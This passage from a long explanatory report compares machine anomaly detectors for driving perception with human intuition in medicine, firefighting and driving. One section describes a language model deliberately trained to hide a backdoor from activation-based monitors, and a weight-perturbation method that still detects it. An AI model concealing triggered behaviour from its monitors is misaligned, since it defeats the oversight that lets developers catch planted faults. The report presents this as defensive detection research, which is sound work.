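The group also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations using a few features from a large learned set. People can often interpret these features individually. One detector counted the features that were active for a new question but had never been active for a trusted one. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The autoencoders were trained on activations from the original Llama model, so they may have missed features that the model acquired while learning the faulty rules. The result is therefore only weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general.

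Detectors did better when they could also use the unlabelled test questions as a group. The best of these detectors averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This kind of method could help engineers search recordings after a drive, but a moving car can't wait for a large batch of future inputs.

### Disturbing the weights

A model can also learn to hide unusual processing from a detector that reads its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore examines how the model's answers depend on its weights. The method makes many small random changes to the weights. After each change, it measures the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, using the model's original answers as the labels.

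Suppose an image network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. Weakening its wing detector should increase the loss on most ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. If the network instead labels a picture "aeroplane" because of a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to respond to, that picture's loss depends on other weights, so it changes differently when the weights are altered. The method flags a new input when its loss correlates poorly with the losses on trusted examples.

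A backdoor is a planted response that a model gives when its input contains a trigger. Keenan and colleagues trained one language model to hide its backdoor from Mahalanobis detectors. Those detectors then had an AUROC of 0.660, while the team's own method reached 1.000. For image networks, they rated detectors from 0 to 1, with doing nothing scoring 0.5. Their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best rival averaged 0.83. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest rating, and engineers couldn't identify that threshold without knowing which inputs contained the trigger.

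The method was less successful at ordinary novelty detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images similar to that data was 0.865, below the 0.880 for softmax confidence. A plausible reason is that attackers build a backdoor as a separate mechanism, while the network may process an unfamiliar object through its usual mechanisms.

The method is also slow. It took about 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre chip, averaged over a batch of 12,000 images, or roughly 0.015 seconds with fewer weight changes. For an 8-billion-parameter language model, it took 26 seconds per input. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, then using their own method to confirm its alarms.

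### Monitors for perception networks

Most of the evidence above comes from language models with at most eight billion parameters, and researchers had planted most of the anomalies. The image results come from classifiers, and Keenan and colleagues used small ones. None of these experiments involved a vehicle, a robot or a live sensor, so they provide little evidence of how often such a monitor would catch a misleading camera on the road.

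Engineers can apply a simpler form of the same idea to perception networks. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on (positive output) or off (zero). An activation-pattern monitor stores, for each class, which neurons were on for each correctly labelled training image. When the network labels a new image, the monitor counts how many neurons differ from the closest stored pattern for that class.

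Suppose the stored patterns for "pedestrian" are 110100 and 110110. A new image with the pattern 011001 differs from them in four and five places, so a monitor that allows only one difference raises an alarm. With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so even familiar images will often produce patterns that aren't stored. Engineers therefore have to monitor a small selection of neurons or allow more differences, and both choices let more unfamiliar inputs pass.

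On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a neuron responds. In the proof by Hein and colleagues, an input's on/off pattern eventually stops changing as the input grows, while confidence keeps rising. A monitor that stores only patterns would then give the same result however large the input became, but one that stores each neuron's normal range of values could detect the growth.

Neuron coverage, a related measure for test sets, is the share of neurons that at least one test input has activated above a chosen level. If tests activate 80 of 100 neurons, coverage is 80%, and a later input that activates one of the other 20 causes behaviour that the tests didn't examine. But even with full coverage, the tests may have missed some combinations, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights.

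### What an explanation adds to an alarm

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that a monitor may be able to flag an anomaly without describing the mechanism behind it in detail. But the cause can matter a great deal to the system that receives the alarm, as it does when a lens is dirty. An alarm that also reports "camera image unchanged while the wheels are turning" identifies the faulty sensor and therefore which data the planner should distrust.

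Concept-based explanations are one way to add information to a monitor's alarm. Developers collect images with and without a concept, such as standing water, and find the direction in the network's activations that best separates them. A new image's position along that direction is its score for the concept, and the monitor can include the highest scores with the alarm.

Developers have to choose the concepts, so a hazard that nobody foresaw has no concept of its own. The monitor might label a steel beam hanging off a trailer as "trailer" and "shadow", which would make a justified alarm look like a false one. Sparse autoencoders find features without a prepared list, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

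Software can also group alarms before anyone has identified their causes. Keenan and colleagues tested this on one small network, mapping images by how similarly their losses responded to weight changes. Images with a backdoor trigger, adversarial images and unfamiliar pictures of house numbers formed separate groups. If the method also works on driving data, engineers could review alarms one group at a time instead of thousands individually.

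## How do people sense that something is wrong, and how often are they right?

People often sense that something is wrong before they can explain it. A nurse may call a doctor to a patient whose readings are normal, and a driver may slow down without being able to say why. Brain recordings and interviews with experts partly explain how such feelings arise. The best measurements of their accuracy come from medicine. A doctor's unease about a child can be evidence of serious illness, but in general practice most of these alarms are false because serious illness is rare.

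### The brain's response to a broken pattern

When something sudden or unexpected happens, people show an orienting response. They stop and turn towards the source, their pupils widen, and their hearts briefly slow. If a sound keeps repeating without consequence, the response fades, and a change in the sound brings it back. The Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov suggested that the brain builds a model of recent events and responds when a new event doesn't match it.

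Electrodes on the scalp can record faster reactions. In a typical experiment, a person hears a long series of tones, perhaps one in ten of which differs in pitch from the rest. Researchers average the brain's responses to many odd tones, because a single response is hard to separate from other brain activity, and subtract the average response to the standard tones. The difference is a dip in voltage about 100 to 250 milliseconds after the change in pitch, known as mismatch negativity. It occurs even when the person is reading a book and ignoring the tones. The P300, a rise in voltage that peaks 300 milliseconds or more after a rare event, depends much more on attention and is largest when the person is watching or listening for that event.

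Many researchers interpret mismatch negativity as a sign that the brain predicted one tone and received another. Part of the effect probably has a simpler cause, which is that neurons tuned to the standard tone respond less and less as it repeats, while those tuned to the odd tone still respond strongly. But an odd tone usually produces a larger response in a regular series than in a varied series where it is just as rare, so the broken pattern seems to matter too.

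Like a high novelty score, these responses indicate a change from a pattern, whether or not the change is dangerous. The patterns are learned over seconds or minutes, whereas a nurse's worry about a patient draws on years of experience.

### Recognising a situation, and noticing that it doesn't fit

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire crew commanders make decisions under time pressure. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, he reported that in over 80% of cases the commander used experience to recognise the situation as typical of a certain kind, which brought a typical course of action to mind. Klein had expected commanders to compare two options, but he found evidence of this in less than 12% of cases.

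Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. He and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his research on errors of intuition, later described the process in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The commander thinks of one plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, he does it. If it has a flaw, he modifies it, and if he can't easily do that, he considers the next most plausible action.

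Recognising a situation also creates expectations about what will happen next. If events contradict them, the commander has reason to doubt that he recognised the situation correctly. If he doesn't notice the contradiction, he may keep acting on a mistaken view of the situation. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a 1995 talk to wildland firefighters, Klein said that the model can also help explain bad decisions.

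In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it flared up again, so he pulled them back to the living room. He then felt that something wasn't right and ordered everyone out. Soon after they left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but when the researchers questioned him further, they identified three expectations that the fire had violated.

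| What he expected of a kitchen fire | What he observed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Water would weaken it | It roared back | The water wasn't reaching the main fire |
| The living room would be fairly cool | The room was very hot | Heat was rising through the floor |
| A fire that hot would be loud | It was quiet | The floor muffled the noise |

The lieutenant noticed that his observations didn't fit a kitchen fire. He didn't work out that there was a fire beneath him, but leaving the building was a safe response to almost any explanation.

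The story shows how such a feeling could arise, but not how often such feelings are right. It is a recollection, and Kahneman and Klein warn that decision makers can't be relied on to explain their decisions accurately. The story is also famous because it ended well. If a hundred commanders withdrew their crews on a similar feeling and one floor collapsed, people would probably remember only that case. A commander who felt nothing before a collapse might not survive to be interviewed.

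Research on nurses in neonatal intensive care offers somewhat stronger evidence. Some of these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme. Their agreement suggests that the cues are real, but it doesn't show how many infections the nurses missed.

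### When is an intuition worth trusting?

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but largely agreed. They adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, even if the person can't identify the cue.

People can develop skilled intuition only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing meet these conditions fairly well. A burning building usually gives some signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Stock picking fails the first condition because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

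Feedback can also mislead. In an example that Kahneman and Klein take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, an early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid, because he had infected them, and each case seemed to confirm his intuition.

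People's confidence in an intuition doesn't show whether it comes from skill. They tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak or repetitive. Experts also may not notice where their expertise ends. A doctor can be very good at some diagnoses and poor at others, yet feel just as sure about both.

### Hazards that nobody has met

People cannot practise recognising a hazard that has never occurred, because they have had no cues to learn and no feedback on their judgements. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged. The firefighters had never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves, so their experience of other fires could mislead them.

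People can learn what is normal and notice departures from it. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as one mark of genuine expertise. According to *A Reflective Verbalization Strategy to Trigger Alternative Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2025), doctors feel reassured when a case fits their mental picture of a disease and alarmed when it doesn't.

People can sense a new hazard only if it disturbs something they can perceive and have expectations about. A basement fire heats the living room, but black ice can look just like a wet road. *Physicians' appraisal of parental concerns* (2025), an interview study with doctors, observes that doctors can't worry about what they don't know, though a lack of knowledge can also make them concerned sooner. Both seem plausible, since an unfamiliar disease that starts like a cold will cause no alarm, while a new doctor may be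 alarmed by a harmless rash that a colleague has seen many times.

Feedback on such alarms is also often poor. If a commander withdraws his crew and the floor holds, he may never learn whether it was close to collapsing. People can therefore become good at noticing that something doesn't fit and still be bad at judging how dangerous it is.

### Doctors' feelings about sick children

In 2004, general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium, recorded their impressions of 3,890 children with acute illnesses. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, defined a gut feeling as an intuitive sense that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. The doctors recorded it at the end of the consultation, before any test results were available, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a yes. Hospital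 records later showed that 21 of the children had been admitted with a serious infection.

Doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of those 21 children and about 107 others. Per thousand children, that is about three hits, two misses and 28 false alarms. Only one in nine of these feelings was correct, but they were 22 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the rest (a likelihood ratio of 22).

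The researchers also looked at 3,369 children whose illness had not seemed serious on clinical assessment. Six of them had a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of those six, and with 44 children who had no serious infection. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, so a gut feeling raised the chance of serious infection from about 0.2% to just over 4%. This ratio is very uncertain because it rests on only two correct warnings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors also referred more of the children they were worried about, and the extra hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

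A larger English study didn't confirm the result. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling for 20% of them, compared with 3% in Belgium. These children were more than twice as likely as the others to be admitted to hospital within 30 days, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as age, wheezing and a chest that drew in with each breath.

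The third study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), enrolled 162 children with fever in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. Of these children, 46 had a serious bacterial infection. The following figures are per thousand children, calculated from the counts in each study.

| Study | Serious outcomes | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
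|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, general practice and community paediatrics | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 27.5 | 22 |
| England, general practice | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 200 | 1.9 |
| Riga, emergency department | 284 | 142 | 142 | 117 | 3.1 |

The studies differ in what they counted as a serious outcome. The English study counted any hospital admission for a respiratory infection, including illnesses that may have worsened weeks after the consultation. When Turnbull and colleagues counted only admissions within seven days, the unadjusted link with gut feeling was stronger, but it again weakened after adjustment. Antibiotics may also have prevented some admissions, since 82% of the children who prompted a gut feeling received a prescription, against 26% of the others. Turnbull and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much.

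The wording of the question probably matters more. The English doctors and nurses seem to have used "something is wrong" for almost any child who was clearly unwell. The sign most strongly linked to their gut feeling was crackling in the lungs, which anyone trained to use a stethoscope can hear. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at the 242 children whose illness seemed mild but who still prompted a gut feeling, a group closer to the Belgian definition. They found no link with admission, but there were too few cases to rule one out.

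In Riga, 21 of the 23 correct gut feelings concerned children who already showed a recognised warning sign such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. A gut feeling can therefore summarise visible signs fairly well without adding anything to them. The Belgian study is still the best evidence that the feeling can add something, but this evidence comes from two children.

Experience had no consistent effect. More experienced doctors reported gut feelings less often in Belgium and more often in England, and in Belgium their feelings were no more accurate. In Riga, qualified paediatricians wrongly suspected 8% of the children without a serious infection, compared with 26% for doctors in training. But the paediatricians recognised only 39% of the serious infections, compared with 61% for doctors in training. This may be partly because the paediatricians needed stronger evidence before they worried.

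The Riga doctors were better at recognising children who were not seriously ill. They felt reassured about 46 children, and only two of those had a serious infection.

Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that vaccination has made serious infections so rare that doctors have less experience of them than they used to. A successful safety measure can therefore weaken the intuition people need to recognize the remaining cases.

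### Nurses who worry

Hospital nurses spend long periods with the same patients and often see within hours whether they were right to worry, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. In *The fifth vital sign*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards of a US teaching hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. The nurses rated each patient at the start of every shift and updated the rating when their worry changed, which produced records for 31,159 patient-shifts.

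On an average day, 1.5 patients in a thousand became ill enough to need intensive care. After a score of 3 or 4, the figure was 26 in a thousand, and after a score of 4 it was 58. The AUROC for predicting a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the scores.

Most of the nurses' worries were therefore not followed by a transfer, but a patient can deteriorate and recover on the ward. Reviewers who didn't know the scores examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and confirmed that the patient had deteriorated in 77% of them. The rate was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the rest. These figures don't show how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed, because the reviewers examined only cases that a nurse had flagged.

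Acting on a nurse's worry can also change the outcome used to judge whether the worry was justified. When a worry score rose to 4 during a shift, nurses contacted a doctor or another clinician in 98% of cases. The call itself might have led to a transfer, which would make the nurse look right, or to treatment that made a transfer unnecessary, which would look like a false alarm. The study also couldn't separate intuition from conscious analysis of the patient's readings, because the scores combined both.

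Earlier evidence was weaker. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), a systematic review, found that nurses often described worry before a patient's vital signs changed, but all the studies it reviewed were retrospective. A nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember more worry than she felt at the time. Many hospitals' early-warning tools now include nurses' worry as a reason to call for help, but *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 22 articles, notes that the meaning of "worry" is not always clear.

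### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes report a hunch about a mammogram before searching it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested this by showing each image for half a second. The radiologists distinguished normal from abnormal images better than chance, but did no better than chance at locating the abnormality. To some extent, they could also identify abnormal cases from an image of the patient's other breast. They were evidently responding to a general property of the tissue rather than to a visible lump.

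Their accuracy was about 1 on a statistic called d′. If each image gives the viewer a weaker or stronger impression of abnormality, d′ is the difference between the average impression from abnormal images and the average from normal ones, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the viewer does no better than guessing. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

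*Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), an article in the hospital newsletter BWH Bulletin, reports that the radiologists identified abnormal mammograms about 75% of the time. At a d′ of 1, a viewer who catches 75% of abnormal images also flags about 37% of normal ones. If five of every thousand women screened had cancer, that viewer would catch about four of the cancers, miss one and wrongly flag about 370 healthy women, which is too many errors for a glimpse to replace a proper examination.

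*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) replicated the basic finding and found that untrained people performed at chance even with unlimited time. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues reported that the signal is present in some mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, taken from women who later developed cancer.

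However, individual impressions are unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists glimpsed the same images twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, only 13 reached 0.6, the usual minimum for a reliable measurement. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

### Drivers and developing hazards

Hazard-perception tests measure how early a driver notices that a situation is becoming dangerous. Learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass one since 2002. They watch 14 video clips containing 15 developing hazards, such as a pedestrian about to step into the road, and click when they notice one. They score from zero to five points per hazard, depending on how early they click, and car drivers need 44 out of 75 to pass.

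In research with similar clips, experienced drivers often respond sooner than novices, but not in every study. Response times are hard to interpret because an experienced driver may notice a pedestrian early but not consider the situation dangerous enough to click. Some tests avoid this problem by cutting to a black screen just as the hazard begins to develop and having drivers predict what happens next. Experienced drivers tend to predict better, which suggests that they have learned where to look and what usually follows.

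The clips mostly show kinds of hazard that instructors already know about, so the scores indicate how well people anticipate familiar dangers. The scores provide little evidence about hazards that no driver has seen before.

People can miss even familiar hazards. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked for 1.5 seconds at photographs taken from inside a vehicle and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Ten per cent didn't report a child running towards the road, and more than half didn't see an adult or child standing close to the road.

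### Looking straight at it

In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues showed how much experts can miss while searching for something else. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in five CT scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into several images of the last scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't notice the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

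This effect is called inattentional blindness. The radiologists were searching for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. Expertise offered some protection, since none of the novices saw the gorilla. Skilled basketball players are also more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a video of a basketball game. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can also make inattentional blindness worse.

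Radiologists can miss real disease in the same way that they miss a harmless object such as a gorilla in a lung. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), a review, identified five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology, and the unexpected objects in them included a large breast mass. Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to find another in the same image, according to the review.

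### Rare targets and long watches

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched images resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When people rarely find a target, they tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. These habits save time and reduce false alarms, but they cause more misses. Serious infections among the Belgian children were rarer than the tools in this experiment, at about one in 185.

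Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers watched for two hours as a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, and they tried to report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

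Operators tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm controls the system. Kahneman and Klein call this automation bias, and it may have contributed to the inattention of Uber's operator in Tempe.

### Fear without a cause

Anxiety can feel like a perception of danger even if nothing in the situation is dangerous. In a 1995 study, Arnoud Arntz and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves in short scenarios and rate the danger. Some versions added that the person felt anxious. People with anxiety disorders treated that feeling as evidence and rated those versions as more dangerous, even when the scenario was otherwise safe. People without a disorder based their ratings on the facts of the scenario.

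Even a well-founded worry can be too common to be of much use. In Riga, parents considered their child's illness different from earlier ones in 83% of serious bacterial infections, but also in 58% of other cases. Fear of fever doesn't seem to explain the false alarms. About a third of the parents believed that a temperature above 39 °C was life-threatening, but parents who thought fever was a sign of serious illness were no more likely to say this illness was different.

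Trained crews can make the same mistake with far worse results. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The Navy's investigators considered stress a likely cause of the misreading. The gunboats gave the crew good reason to feel in danger, but the airliner was not a threat.

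## How does machine detection differ from human intuition, and do general-purpose models narrow the gap?

A person's unease and a detector's novelty score both respond to a mismatch with a familiar pattern, but the patterns differ. On 6 November 2026, during a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past the police cars that were holding back traffic. The incident is useful for comparing the two responses because every object in the scene was familiar. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WFTV, 2026). Models trained on vast collections of images and text might supply some of that context.

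### What a driver does at a traffic break

A driver expects the cars ahead to stay in their lanes and keep up with traffic, and a police car weaving slowly across the freeway breaks that expectation. A novelty detector attached to an image classifier measures only whether the police car looks like the training examples. Because the car's appearance matches those examples, the detector can miss its unusual movement.

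Driving software also has a prediction component, and engineers can turn its errors into a novelty score. Suppose it predicts the police car's position two seconds ahead, with a typical sideways error of 0.3 metres, and the car ends up 1.8 metres from that position. The error is six times the typical one, which justifies an alarm even though the label "police car" is correct. But the alarm shows only that the prediction failed. A driver can usually infer that the officers want everyone behind them to slow down, probably because of something further ahead that nobody can see yet. This guess also suggests what the driver should do.

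Drivers also consider the stakes. If slowing down needlessly does 1 unit of harm and hitting debris at speed does 1,000, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the chance of debris is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs doesn't depend on either harm. People also weigh harms imperfectly, as the studies of anxiety and of rare targets show.

An unsure driver can look for longer, change lanes for a better view or ask a passenger, while a basic detector only scores the input it receives. A self-driving car can slow down to gain time, and Waymo's cars can send a question to a remote worker, but engineers have to decide in advance what triggers these steps. The driver can also explain the decision afterwards, though not always accurately, whereas a novelty score includes no explanation.

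Software is better than people at keeping watch because it covers every direction at once, all night, without getting distracted. Lidar measures the distance to the police car to within a few centimetres in the dark, which no driver can do. Software is also more consistent. A network with fixed weights gives essentially the same score each time it processes the same image, whereas many of the radiologists who glimpsed mammograms twice gave different scores. Software may still score similar images differently, since changing single pixels has altered the performance of some detectors.

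### People and networks on altered images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. The participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, chair or aeroplane. They made 85,120 choices in total.

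The best networks matched or beat people on most of the image sets. More training data helped more than a better network design, and one network trained on 300 million images beat people by a wide margin overall. Training networks to resist adversarial attacks made them more vulnerable to other changes, and rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

People and networks still made mistakes on different images. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

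κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong about an image. Suppose a person and a network each label 95% of images correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images by chance. If half of each one's errors fall on the same images, they agree on 95%, and κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that all their errors coincide.

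On 12 of the 17 image sets, the best networks were more accurate than people, but more accurate networks didn't make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, people did better, and the more accurate a network was, the more its errors resembled people's. Most networks, even those with very different designs, made errors on the same images. A second network trained on similar data is therefore a weaker cross-check than it seems, and a person may be a better one.

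The experiment tested whether people and networks could still name familiar objects after their appearance changed, a form of covariate shift. It didn't test whether they sensed danger or recognised that an object was new. People might also have done better with more than 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues chose that limit to be fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, but a driver behind a traffic break has several seconds.

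The choice of test images can also create or hide a gap. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped pictures until most people could no longer recognise the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that the last small crop lowered the recognition rate by an average of 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision programs. This seemed to show that people depend on precise details that machines don't use. When other researchers used a neural network to select the crops, its recognition rate fell by a moderately large amount and people's fell by a small amount.

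The networks of 2021 are no longer a good guide to the best current ones. One of them, CLIP, was trained on 400 million images paired with text and came close to people on every measure that Geirhos and colleagues used. Researchers have since used CLIP and large language models to look for hazards. Such models are harder to test on unfamiliar images, because outsiders can't easily check what their enormous training datasets contain.

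The difference between machine and human errors is also a practical problem on the road. SFist, summarising a CNN investigation in June 2026, reports that experts thought robotaxis succeed and fail in fundamentally different ways from human drivers.

### Asking a language model what is out of place

Semantic anomaly detection tries to catch familiar objects in a misleading combination. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, cite Tesla cars that reacted to unlit traffic lights on a lorry and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In both cases the objects themselves were arguably detected correctly. The method has three steps:

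1. **Describe the scene.** Twice a second, an object detector that accepts free-text labels matches the camera image against a long list of objects and places, such as "near the road", and produces a short description.
2. **Ask what is unusual and whether it matters.** A language model, in this case OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answers four questions about each object. Is it common to see while driving? Can it influence the car's behaviour? Can the car drive safely near it? Could it cause an unsafe manoeuvre? The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.
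3. **Choose a response.** The car might continue, slow down or stop somewhere safe. Elhafsi and colleagues left this step to later work.

The prompt includes a worked example of a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light. At a traffic break, the description might be "police car with flashing lights in the lane ahead". A language model may well have learned about traffic breaks from its training text. But a single image doesn't show the police car weaving, so a description based on it could omit the most important clue.

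Elhafsi and colleagues tested the first two steps in a driving simulator with 50 anomalies and 1,585 ordinary observations. They compared the language model with Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, a detector that estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is.

| Method | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with correct scene descriptions | 100% | 8% |
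| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

At two observations a second, a 22% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. On drives past ordinary traffic lights, the rate was 46%. The object detector caused many of these errors. It sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a nonexistent billboard, and the language model then reasoned from that description.

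The scoring was also generous, because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged at least one observation while the anomaly was in view. If an anomaly stayed in view for ten observations, a monitor that flagged 22% of observations at random would have a 92% chance of catching it (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Luck probably doesn't explain the result, though, because the Mahalanobis detector raised almost as many false alarms and caught only about half the anomalies.

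When the car's object detector made a mistake in an ordinary scene, the language model raised an alarm only 9% of the time, compared with 80% for SCOD at a similar false-alarm rate. A car would need both kinds of monitor, because the detector can misidentify an object or correctly identify one that is in a misleading place.

A second experiment tested whether such alarms predict failure. A robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls, sometimes with an extra object nearby that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these misleading objects and only 16% of the harmless ones, so it mostly agreed with human judgement. But when a misleading object was present, it raised an alarm in 83% of the episodes where the robot failed and 90% of those where it succeeded. The robot failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object,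 often for no clear reason. A monitor can therefore flag the objects that people would expect to cause trouble without being able to predict which ones will make a particular machine fail.

### Slowing down before the answer arrives

A written answer takes too long if the car keeps driving at full speed. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) therefore combines a fast alarm with a slow assessment. The fast stage uses a language model to convert each scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored embeddings of ordinary scenes. The simplest novelty score is the negative of the highest cosine similarity, so a scene that resembles none of the stored ones gets a high score. This is a nearest-neighbour detector that works on descriptions instead of images.

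An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and selects a response. While the model runs, the controller keeps the vehicle on a path from which it can still reach any of several safe places. This usually slows the vehicle, much as Hogan slowed down at his first traffic break.

The following times come from tests in which a small computer for robots queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over the internet. The last column shows how far a car moving at 30 metres a second would travel in that time.

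| Step | Average time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and describe objects | 0.025 s | 0.8 m |
| Compute the embedding, small model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.8 m |
| Compute the embedding, larger model (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 10 m |
| Written reasoning, GPT-3.5 | 3.1 s | 93 m |
| Written reasoning, GPT-4 | 18.9 s | 566 m |

The fast stage can be accurate. On simulated driving scenes with correct descriptions, the detector caught 95% of anomalies with Mistral and 69% with MPNet, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With embeddings that CLIP computed directly from the images, it caught 86% at the same rate. But when the stored images came only from routes on which the car never passed an anomaly, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the new routes looked slightly different and CLIP still confused a new appearance with a new meaning.

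The slow stage is needed because many anomalies are harmless. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. In a larger test, GPT-4 received text descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it called for a safety response in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

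In 500 simulated drone flights, the controller that allowed for the delay always reached the place the language model had chosen as safe. A planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that began planning only after the alarm did so in 15%. The controller doesn't ensure that the chosen place is safe, and it guarantees reaching that place only if the model answers in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, less than half the average time GPT-3.5 took in the later test.

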